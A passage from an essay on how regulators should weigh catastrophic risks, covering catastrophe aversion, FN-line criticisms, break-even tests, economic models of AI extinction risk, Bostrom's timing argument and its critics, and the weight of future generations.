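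It also matters who dies together. The American president and vice president travel separately. If each flight has a one in a million chance of crashing, separate flights cut the chance of losing both leaders from one in a million to one in a trillion, though they nearly double the chance of losing at least one. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice for a family of four who must fly, knowing that one of four planes is defective but not which one. If they split up, exactly one will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die and a 75% chance that they all live. Expected deaths are one in either case, but Schelling thought the family should fly together and society should encourage them to. Giving large disasters extra weight based only on the number of deaths can't fit both cases.

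Public alarm is another common reason for giving more weight to large disasters. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept far more harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. But alarm depends on much more than the death toll. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argue against using any function of the number of deaths to model an accident's effect on society, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it badly damaged the American nuclear industry because people took it as a warning about other reactors.

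This argument is usually made against formulas that give extra weight to large death tolls, but it applies equally to a formula that only counts deaths. If Slovic and his colleagues are right, L can limit deaths, but a regulator who wants to limit a technology's whole social impact needs something else.

### Keeney's conflict between equality and catastrophe

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the American decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for sharing risk equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion.

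Suppose a hazard can either kill one particular villager for certain or give each of two villagers an independent 50% chance of dying. Expected deaths are one in both cases, and many people would think it fairer to share the risk. But sharing it replaces one certain death with a 25% chance of no deaths, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Let u(n) stand for how good it is, in the regulator's view, for n people to die. A regulator who prefers to share the risk must hold that

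¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1)

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1). So the same regulator must prefer a coin toss between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion. Keeney proved that, in general, anyone who judges outcomes by the number of deaths and always prefers to share risk more equally must prefer a gamble that could cause a larger disaster to a certain loss equal to the gamble's expected deaths.

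One way to resolve this is to deny that only the number of deaths matters. A regulator might like the shared risk because it is fair, without liking the chance that both villagers die. The best option is then for the villagers to draw lots, which gives each a 50% chance of dying and ensures that exactly one does.

Drawing lots avoids the conflict because the two risks are no longer independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) show that equalizing risks can make a catastrophe more or less likely, depending on how the risks are related. In one of their examples, one person has a 50% chance of dying and another has an independent 25% chance, so the probability that both die is 12.5%. A policy then gives each of them a 37.5% chance. The probability that both die falls to zero if the policy also ensures that at most one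 can die, but rises to 37.5% if they can only die together.

In the disasters that matter most here, people die together and already face much the same risk. Making a collider or a virus laboratory safer lowers everyone's risk and makes catastrophe less likely, so it doesn't conflict with equality. Keeney's result is a better objection to siting policies, such as moving a dangerous plant away from a city so that a few villagers bear the whole risk.

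In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) argues that when everyone shares the same fate, the population is like a single person taking a risk, so a policy should respect what each person can expect from it. A one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people gives each person the same chance of dying as a lottery that is certain to kill 8,000 of them, so nobody has a reason to prefer the lottery for the sake of their own survival. Fleurbaey suspects that people want to avoid the catastrophe mainly because they worry that later generations may never exist. I think they also worry about their children and whatever else they hope will outlast them, but these concerns have little to do with whether chemical plants need a steep line.

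### What people say they prefer

Surveys provide little evidence that the public wants regulators to give large accidents extra weight. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, most people preferred the risk with the larger but rarer disaster. Three showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed.

In a 1995 study, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% said it would be, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether to reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300, more than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut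 expected deaths by 10%.

The three exceptions are quite particular. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), a reply to Keeney, Hammerton and colleagues asked whether it was better for one unidentified person in a group of 100 to die for certain or for all 100 to run independent risks of 1 in 100, which carry a 26% chance of two or more deaths. Of 118 people, 100 chose the certain death. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 out of 53 chose the independent risks. The second exception is a study of 22 senior French administrators responsible for local safety, who might expect to be blamed for a disaster. The third asked about nuclear accidents, which people dread more than most other hazards.

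Wording also has a large effect. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Among participants told how many would die under each option, 78% preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. Among those told how many would be saved under the same options, 72% preferred to save 200 for certain. Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain option.

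These surveys are good evidence against the claim that the public demands a steep line for ordinary industrial accidents, but much weaker evidence about what policy should be. Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people, and all were hypothetical. Some answers may also reflect psychophysical numbing, in which each further death makes less of an impression as the total rises. Feeling little difference between 100,000 deaths and 200,000 does not show that the second 100,000 people matter less.

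People's answers may also depend on the role they imagine themselves in. In a review for HSE, published in Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2007), *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, Michael Spackman suggests that the scale of an accident may matter to people as citizens but matter less to them as railway users who want to get home safely. Because a regulator acts for citizens, this gives some support to extra weight for large disasters. However, the London respondents were judging a general statement and still rejected it.

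A newer experiment points the other way from most older ones. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, asked university students to judge risks to other people's health as impartial spectators. The students were averse to risk over losses of health and disliked giving people unequal risks in advance. The losses were of health in general, so the experiment doesn't overturn the findings on mass deaths, but it weakens the claim that people simply prefer to take risks with other people's lives.

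### How FN lines give inconsistent rankings

A regulator who wants to give large disasters extra weight needs a rule for doing so, and an FN line is a bad one. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. This happens because the verdict depends only on the point where an activity's curve is highest relative to the line.

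*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Høj, 2023) sets out their counterexample. The limit is F ≤ 1/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. One plant has an accident that kills ten people once every ten years, and another has an accident that kills 100 people once a century, so each is exactly at the limit. If a regulator treats the two plants as one system and adds their allowances, the limit becomes 2/N. Accidents that kill at least ten people happen 0.11 times a year and the new limit is 0.2, so the combined system uses only 55% of its allowance. If the regulator keeps the original limit, only 0.1 is allowed, and the combined system fails. Two plants that are each exactly at the limit should be exactly at the limit together, as they are under a limit on expected deaths, because expected deaths add.

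The same flaw can reverse a ranking. Suppose a town must choose between plant A, which on average kills ten people once every ten years, and plant B, which on average kills 100 people nine times every 1,000 years. A's curve reaches the line and B's reaches 90% of it, so B looks safer. But suppose the town already has a plant that kills 100 people once a century on average. The combined curve then reaches 1.1 times the line if the town adds A and 1.9 times the line if it adds B, so A looks safer. The old plant carries the same risk whichever new one the town builds, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

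Activities that only just meet the same FN line can also differ widely in expected deaths. In his slides *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj compares an activity that can have only one size of accident with one that touches the line at every size from 1 to 1,000 deaths. Both just pass, but the second causes 7.5 times as many expected deaths. If it touched the line at every size up to 8 billion deaths, the ratio would be about 23.

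Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility. The regulator gives every possible accident a harm score, multiplies each score by the accident's probability and adds up the results. If the score is the number of deaths, N, the total is expected deaths. If it is N^a with a above 1, large accidents get extra weight. Because the scores add up, the old plant contributes the same amount to both options and can't change which has the lower total. With a = 1, plant B is always slightly better, at 0.9 against 1 for plant A. With a = 2, plant A is always much better, at 10 against 90. The inconsistency is therefore a reason to give up FN lines, but not an argument against catastrophe aversion.

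### How much the exponent matters

A limit of this kind has the form p × N^a ≤ L. For very large disasters, the exponent a matters more than L. The table uses L = 1,000 and a disaster that kills all 8 billion people.

| a | Single deaths that would be equally bad | Highest yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 210 million | 1 in 210,000 |
| 1 | 8 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| 1.1 | 78 billion | 1 in 78 million |
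| 1.5 | 720 trillion | 1 in 720 billion |
| 2 | 64 billion billion | 1 in 64 million billion |

The value of 0.84 is Rheinberger's estimate from an experiment on road accidents. Those accidents involved only a few deaths, so nobody should apply the estimate to human extinction, but it shows how much a small departure from 1 can change the cap. Raising a from 1 to 1.1 has about the same effect as cutting L to a tenth.

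An exponent of 2 is hard to defend at any scale. Høj values preventing one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With a = 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people would then do nearly 7 trillion francs' worth of harm beyond the deaths themselves, while the world's annual output is less than 100 trillion francs. He recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of including them implicitly in the slope of a line.

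The bound p ≤ L/N can account for much of this without an exponent. If a virus would kill 100 million people, and another 50 million would die because hospitals and food supplies failed, N is 150 million. At L = 1,000, the cap on the virus's yearly probability falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 150,000. Someone who thinks the cap should be a thousand times lower would have to explain what other losses make up the difference.

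## Can a technology's benefits justify a higher limit?

Giving large disasters extra weight lowers the probability of catastrophe that society allows, while counting a technology's benefits usually raises it, sometimes by a factor of more than a million. A limit of 1,000 expected deaths a year applies equally to a cure for cancer and a new kind of chewing gum, and most economists would call that a serious fault.

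Their alternative is a break-even test. Let V0 be the value of people's lives without the technology and V1 the value with it, on a scale where everyone's death counts as zero. If adopting the technology carries a one-off probability x of killing everyone, its expected value is (1 − x) × V1. Adopting it is better than never having it if

(1 − x) × V1 > V0, and therefore x < 1 − V0/V1

With V0 = 100 and V1 = 125, the break-even risk is 20%, or 1.6 billion expected deaths. This is 1.6 million times as high as the annual risk allowed by L = 1,000, which is 1 in 8 million.

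Under the same formula, even a very small benefit would justify breaking the limit. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1 in 8 million chance of death reduces life expectancy by about two and a half minutes. A technology that gave everyone three extra minutes of life would therefore be worth that risk under the break-even test.

A technology can pass the test even when waiting would be better, because the test compares adopting now with never adopting. Suppose the technology with V1 = 125 carries a 10% risk today. Its expected value is 112.5, which is above 100. But if ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 1%, and the delay would lower V1 only to 120, the expected value of waiting is 118.8.

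### How much is more money worth?

The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if γ is 3, an eighth.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) applied this to AI that might make everyone rich or kill everyone. He started from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. In the United States, it is about $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. That makes a year of life worth $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year.

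The table uses his formula for the value of life. It gives the break-even risk if everyone's consumption jumped once and then stayed level.

| Consumption rises | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| Without limit | Anything under 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life has a ceiling, however rich people become. At γ = 2, people are already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify at most a one in seven risk of death. When γ is 1, there is no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that result unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

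In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that people use it. They should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, because another year's growth is then no longer worth the risk. With γ = 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is one in three. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the cumulative risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start under either value of γ. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

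His second model calculates the largest risk that would still be worth taking, so he doesn't have to guess the actual risk. It treats the danger as a one-time risk at the start. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Effect of AI if it goes well | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
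| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% is half the 14.3% in the earlier table because ordinary growth would eventually have brought half of the benefit anyway. The last row is much higher because longer lives are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but in his model an extra year of life keeps its value as lives get longer, apart from the discount on later years. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% in one of his examples where AI also halves the death rate.

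Even the lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, amounts to about 150 million expected deaths. Jones acknowledges that in his models a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people would disagree.

### A much stricter answer from a similar model

Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask nearly the same question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and get far lower figures. They compare growth of 1.75% a year under human control with growth of about 30% after AI takes over the economy, and discount the future at 3% a year. They find that a planner should accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 (their text gives 0.0028% by mistake), and about 0.001%, or 1 in 87,000, if it is 2. They prefer values of γ above 1 and conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety.

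The gap between 1 in 87,000 and the 4.9% that Jones finds at γ = 2 comes mainly from how they value a year of life, and has little to do with AI. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to stay alive, and give life at that minimum a value of zero. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. If that were true of the average American, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year. When γ is 2, that multiple also makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years' consumption, whereas Jones estimates six years' consumption from what Americans actually pay for safety. With Jones's estimate in Growiec and Prettner's equations, the break-even risk would be about 8%.

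So their strictest figures are hard to believe, but the acceptable risk still falls steeply as γ rises. Their paper also shows how little weight discounting can give to distant deaths. With γ at 1.5, their planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over.

Even a probability of 1 in 87,000 means about 92,000 expected deaths. When the promised benefits are this large, the break-even test allows far more than 1,000 expected deaths at any plausible value of γ.

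### Putting a price on a small risk

For small risks, a simpler method that doesn't require γ is to multiply the probability of death by the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 risk costs each person $1,000, so a technology that imposes it should bring each person at least $1,000 worth of benefits, or $8 trillion in total for 8 billion people.

Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman use this kind of calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without counting future generations. They consider spending to reduce a risk, but the same arithmetic applies to a technology that adds one.

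Valuing deaths in dollars also allows a death limit to be compared with a technology's benefits. At $10 million each, a thousand expected deaths cost $10 billion, so L = 1,000 is too strict if the technology is worth more than $10 billion a year and too loose if it is worth less. Posner put the benefits of the RHIC collider at $250 million a year. Even before subtracting the cost of the machine, that would justify only 25 expected deaths a year, or a 1 in 320 million yearly chance of killing everyone. Kent accepted that a collider's discoveries might justify a looser limit, but on Posner's figure, counting the benefits would lower RHIC's limit from 1,000 expected deaths a year to 25.

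The method has two weaknesses here. First, estimates of the value of a statistical life come from how people trade money against small risks, such as a slightly more dangerous job, and may not apply to large risks. Someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death might refuse any sum for a 50% chance. Second, the value depends on how rich people are, so using local values gives less weight to deaths in poor countries. At the $50,000 per life that Posner used for extinction, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would be valued at $5 per person.

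Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, uses the value of a statistical life only for AI's ordinary risks. He estimates their probability at 0.002% to 0.006% over a century and their cost at up to $4.32 trillion. He thinks a ban is reasonable for uses of AI that might end humanity, because the probability of that outcome is so hard to estimate.

A regulator could also raise the limit for more valuable activities. *Societal risk and societal benefits* (Skjong and Eknes, 2002) does this for ships, using death rates at work and on scheduled flights as benchmarks. Its limits for different types of ship vary by a factor of between ten and a hundred. Even if the most valuable technologies were allowed a hundred times the usual limit, L would rise from 1,000 to 100,000 and the cap on the probability of killing everyone would be 1 in 80,000 a year, which is still far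 below 20%.

### Subtracting the lives a technology saves

Someone who distrusts money values can compare deaths with deaths. If a technology prevents S deaths a year, a limit on net deaths becomes

p × N ≤ L + S

About 62 million people die each year. A technology that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 620,000 people, so with L = 1,000 it could have a yearly extinction risk of nearly 8 in 100,000, or about 0.8% over a century. The original limit then hardly matters, since 620,000 of the 621,000 permitted deaths come from subtracting the lives saved.

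This calculation gives every death equal weight, although saving a life only postpones a death. Many of the 620,000 people saved each year would be old. If each gained ten years, the technology would add 6.2 million years of life annually. Extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8 billion people, or 320 billion years in total. Counting years instead of deaths lowers the permitted risk to about 1 in 52,000 a year, a quarter of the original figure.

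The subtraction should also include only deaths that no safer alternative would have prevented. If existing drugs could save half of the 620,000 people at the same cost, at most the other half should count as a benefit of the dangerous technology.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about human extinction, finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a very high risk of extinction can be worth taking to build AI far more capable than people. He considers only what would be best for people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He therefore rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette and compares building such an AI to a dangerous operation for a fatal disease.

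His simplest model is the break-even test with value measured in years of life. People now have about 40 years left on average. If AI cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. The break-even risk would then be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The paper is mainly about how long to wait, though the 97% figure drew most of the attention. People keep dying during the wait, at a rate of about 2.5% a year if they have 40 years left on average. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. A year's delay then lowers the risk by about two percentage points. It also exposes each person to a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which matters only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the expected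 loss is about two points as well. The two nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months, after which the risk is still almost 19%, or 1.5 billion expected deaths.

The best delay in the model depends heavily on the assumptions. If the initial risk is 50%, it is about nine years. If research makes no progress, the best choice at that risk is to launch immediately, or never to launch if future years are discounted at 3%. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after the AI is built, when researchers can study the system itself. In many versions of his model, it is therefore best to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

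Delay would do much less harm if the goal were humanity's survival rather than each person's. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk from AI against other risks of extinction. If those other risks came to 0.1% a year, waiting would do one twenty-fifth of the harm it does in Bostrom's model. Binder was still surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and warned that it would be rational for people who cared only about their own survival to accept an even higher risk.

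In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers raised the good objection that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. By the 97% calculation, people in the Middle Ages should have taken an elixir with a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years and a 97% chance of killing everyone. If they had taken it, we would almost certainly not be here.

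Bostrom replied that he regards the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, worth studying separately. The paper says that it does not by itself support any policy, and it lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into military programmes or less careful countries. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means that 97% is only the risk at which the average number of years gained, under his assumptions, falls to zero, not a risk anyone should accept.

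### Can faster progress be safer?

Safety itself might be one of the benefits. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the yearly risk of catastrophe as depending on how advanced technology is. If the world has to pass through a dangerous stage before it reaches a safe one, going twice as fast halves the time it spends in danger. At 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 5% if the stage lasts 50 years, and 2.5% if it lasts 25. Stopping halfway would be worst, since the yearly risk would continue forever. Richer societies also have more to lose and can spend more on safety, so the risk may first rise with growth and then fall.

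A yearly limit on expected deaths can allow the more dangerous of two routes to a safe technology and rule out the safer one. Suppose one route takes ten years at a risk of 1 in a million a year, and the other takes a thousand years at 1 in 10 million a year. The slow route is ten times as dangerous overall, but it passes at L = 1,000 with 800 expected deaths a year, while the fast route fails with 8,000. A cumulative limit would correctly rank the fast route as safer.

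But the model helps only if danger comes from the stage the world has reached. If each new invention is a separate gamble, inventing things sooner doesn't change the total risk, and never inventing the most dangerous ones reduces it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show that speeding up dangerous technology can be disastrous if safety measures improve at a fixed pace. In one version of their example, it lowers the chance of long-run survival from 14% to zero. Advocates of faster AI therefore need to show that safety research would speed up too.

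### Nobody asked the people at risk

Nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse an operation. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, was shocked that Bostrom's paper did not discuss consent. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom's paper offers no evidence that they would accept 97%.

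Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and instead proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would be better than leaving the choice to a few company directors, who Growiec and Prettner suspect are unusually willing to gamble with everyone's survival. But a majority can't consent on behalf of the minority. If 60% of people wanted to take a 20% risk, the other 40% would face it against their will.

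A lack of consent can't rule out every imposed risk either, because any death limit above zero also exposes people who never agreed to it. And people who would die during a delay haven't agreed to it. The objection works better as a reason to keep imposed risks far below the break-even point. The Dutch policy factor β already does something similar, allowing 10,000 times as many expected deaths for mountaineering as for a factory. Hardly anyone would feel wronged by a one in a billion risk from a technology that might cure cancer, but many would feel wronged by a one in five risk.

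### Killing some people and rescuing others

A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones, even though four more people would live. Similarly, a company that saves 620,000 people a year doesn't seem to earn the right to kill 620,000 others. If it did, a drug company with a successful medicine would be allowed to run a factory so carelessly that people died.

Vaccines seem to be a counterexample, since regulators approve vaccines that kill a few people and save many more, and most people think they are right to. But nobody knows beforehand whom a vaccine will kill, and each person who takes it has a better chance of surviving, whereas the healthy patient in the hospital is only harmed.

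By that standard, the technology in the subtraction example is a borderline case. It lowers the average person's yearly risk of death by nearly 8 in 100,000 and raises it by the same amount through the risk of extinction. A heart patient might gain from this. A healthy ten-year-old is unlikely to die of disease this year but bears the full risk of extinction, so the child's case is closer to the surgeon's. To respect the objection without ignoring lives saved, a regulator could count each one as a tenth of a death avoided, which would reduce the permitted risk to about 8 in a million a year. The choice of a tenth would be arbitrary, as is the choice to count lives saved in full.

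### Who gains and who loses?

Individuals can differ widely from the average. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. The break-even risk is then 71% for an 80-year-old with eight years left and 25% for a 20-year-old with 60 years left. At a risk of 40%, the older person should favor the launch and the younger one should oppose it.

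Income also affects how much risk a person should accept. In Jones's first model, with γ = 2, an average American should accept growth of 10% a year if the yearly risk of extinction is below 1.7%. Someone with half the average consumption should accept a risk of up to 4%, and someone with twice the average should accept only up to 0.8%. This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies took most of the gains, a poor person would bear the same risk for a much smaller gain.

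Governments often deal with such conflicts by compensating the losers, but an extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so the payment would have to come beforehand. For a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000, that means $1,000 for each person at the American value of a statistical life, or $8 trillion in all. No company could pay that today, but if the technology is as profitable as its supporters expect, its developers should be able to pay some of it. Bostrom also finds that giving extra weight to the worst off in policy favours an earlier launch. That is reasonable for someone who is dying and has nothing else to hope for, but less so for the many poor people who are young and healthy.

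### Benefits that are easy to promise

The people who want to build a technology usually know the most about its benefits and have good reason to exaggerate them. Under the break-even test, exaggerating the benefits raises the acceptable risk. If a technology with V1 = 125 has only a 10% chance of delivering its benefit, the expected gain is 2.5 instead of 25, and the acceptable risk falls from 20% to 2.4%, so an enthusiast who assumes the benefit is certain overstates the acceptable risk about eightfold.

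If γ is 2 or more, no amount of consumption can raise the break-even risk above 14.3%. Claims about medical benefits can raise the acceptable risk much further. In Jones's second model, with γ = 2, assuming that AI halves the death rate multiplies the acceptable risk by six. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years of life justify a risk of 33% and 1,360 extra years justify 97%, but nobody has shown that AI can deliver either extension.

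Ignoring benefits until someone has proved them would also be a mistake, because no new medicine could get started. But a regulator could demand more evidence for a benefit when it is meant to justify more risk. Under the subtraction rule, for example, a technology could be allowed a yearly extinction risk of 8 in 100,000 only once it was already preventing 620,000 deaths a year. Waiting for such results won't work when the first use carries most of the danger, but weaker versions can still provide some evidence. A company that says its next AI will halve the death rate could first show how many deaths its current one has prevented.

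## Do future generations count, and are some probabilities too small to matter?

The caps so far count only people who are alive when the catastrophe happens. If they also counted everyone whom extinction would prevent from being born, N would be far larger and the permitted probability far smaller. The de minimis principle, by contrast, allows people to ignore any probability below some cutoff, whatever is at stake, so the calculation can leave out even human extinction.

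### Ten million times as many lives

Kent estimated how many future lives the destruction of the Earth would prevent. He gave the planet another billion years, rounded its population to 10 billion and counted a life as 100 years, so that 10 billion people live in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, which gives

10 billion × 10 million = 10¹⁷ lives

This is ten million times the number of people now alive, so the highest acceptable probability falls by the same factor. Kent's limit from the rules for radioactive waste drops from 10⁻¹⁵ a year to 10⁻²². At L = 1,000, the cap on the probability of extinction falls from about 1 in 8 million a year to 1 in 100 trillion. Dar's main bound for RHIC, which allowed 120 expected deaths among people alive at the time, would allow an expected loss of two billion lives once future generations are included.

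Kent called the calculation crude. He left out settlements on other planets, which could make the total much larger. He also used the full 10¹⁷ lives, although he supposed only that humanity has "a reasonable chance" of lasting as long as the Earth. If that chance is 10%, the expected number of lives is about 10¹⁶ and the limit is ten times looser.

Future lives also count among a technology's benefits. Suppose a technology has a 1 in a trillion chance each year of killing everyone, but helps engineers deflect asteroids and so cuts the natural risk of extinction by 1 in a billion a year. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, the technology takes an expected 100,000 lives a year and saves an expected 100 million. A limit of 1,000 that counted future lives only as losses would forbid it, even though it makes extinction less likely.

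### Does extinction harm people who are never born?

Kent saw no good reason to value an unknown contemporary above an unknown successor. He pointed out that Britain's radiation guidelines give people at any future time at least as much protection as people get now. But those guidelines protect people who will exist and might fall ill from buried waste. If everyone dies, there will be no later people to protect. Kent raised this problem by asking "a cost to whom?" He thought the loss fell both on the generations who would never live and on us, who would have no descendants, but he conceded that both answers raise difficulties.

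In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) uses the example of a third child she could have had but didn't. Few parents who stop at two believe they have wronged a third, however happy that child would have been. If not creating one happy person wrongs nobody, it is hard to see how not creating 10¹⁷ happy people would wrong anybody. Roberts also describes antinatalists, who go much further and hold that people ought to choose extinction even if everyone born later would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off.

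The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to doubt that an act must be worse for somebody to be wrong. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) discusses policies that change who is later born. Suppose a community picks a cheap energy policy that kills many people generations later. Those people would never have existed under the expensive policy, so the cheap one isn't worse for them. In a later talk, Parfit said the choice is just as wrong as if it were worse for them. That weakens the argument that extinction does no further harm after the last death. It doesn't establish Kent's multiplier, though, because the energy policy kills people who exist, whereas the people extinction prevents from being born never exist.

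Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains how much the answer depends on one's theory of value. If the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is enormously bad. If only effects on particular people matter, the implications are less clear. If preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, extinction may not be bad. Some writers think human extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to other species.

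Being unsure about this doesn't remove the multiplier. Giving each future life a hundredth of the weight of a present one still leaves a multiplier of 100,000. If future lives get no weight at all, the cap of 1 in 8 million still applies, because it comes from the deaths of people now alive.

### Killing everyone and killing almost everyone

Parfit's book ends by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the 99% war could begin a history that might last a billion years.

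With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the total war kills 80 million more. If only these deaths count, the difference between peace and the 99% war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. If Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives also count, the second difference is more than 12 million times the first. Kent asked his readers nearly the same question and didn't know which answer most people would give. He accepted that anyone who thinks the death of everyone is not far worse than the death of nearly everyone will reject his multiplier.

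Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors recover, but they might not. Greaves counts several disasters as potentially about as bad as extinction, including a war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level forever. Suppose a virus would kill 99% of people, with a 10% chance that the rest would then die out. The expected loss would be about 10¹⁶ lives, so at L = 1,000 the yearly probability of such a pandemic could be at most 1 in 10 trillion. Showing that its virus would probably leave some survivors would therefore do little to help a laboratory meet the limit.

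### Should later lives count for less?

Economists usually discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. In Kent's calculation, 100 million lives are lost for each year that humanity misses. At a discount rate of 1%, all the future years together count as 100 years, or 10 billion lives. Adding them to the 10 billion people now alive only doubles the loss from extinction, which is the allowance Posner made for future lives in his calculation for RHIC. At 3%, future lives add only a third to the loss of those now alive.

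Discounting lives in this way has strange results. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years. Money is reasonably discounted because people can invest it and their descendants may be richer, but neither reason makes dying early any less bad for a future person. A better reason to give later lives less weight is that something else may wipe out humanity before they begin.

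### How long would humanity last otherwise?

Humanity will die out eventually, as Greaves points out, so an early extinction takes away only the years that people would otherwise have had. If other causes bring a constant yearly extinction risk of r, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t. Adding up these chances for every future year gives an expected future of about 1/r years, or about 1,000 years for a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. The table keeps Kent's round figure of 10 billion people.

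| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Expected future | Lives lost, including people now alive | Highest yearly probability at L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 20 billion | 1 in 20 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 110 billion | 1 in 110 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 100 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |
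| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 trillion |
| None for a billion years | 1 billion years | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 100 trillion |

If the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year, counting future people multiplies the loss from extinction by 11 instead of ten million. Even the natural risk from asteroids would reduce Kent's total somewhat.

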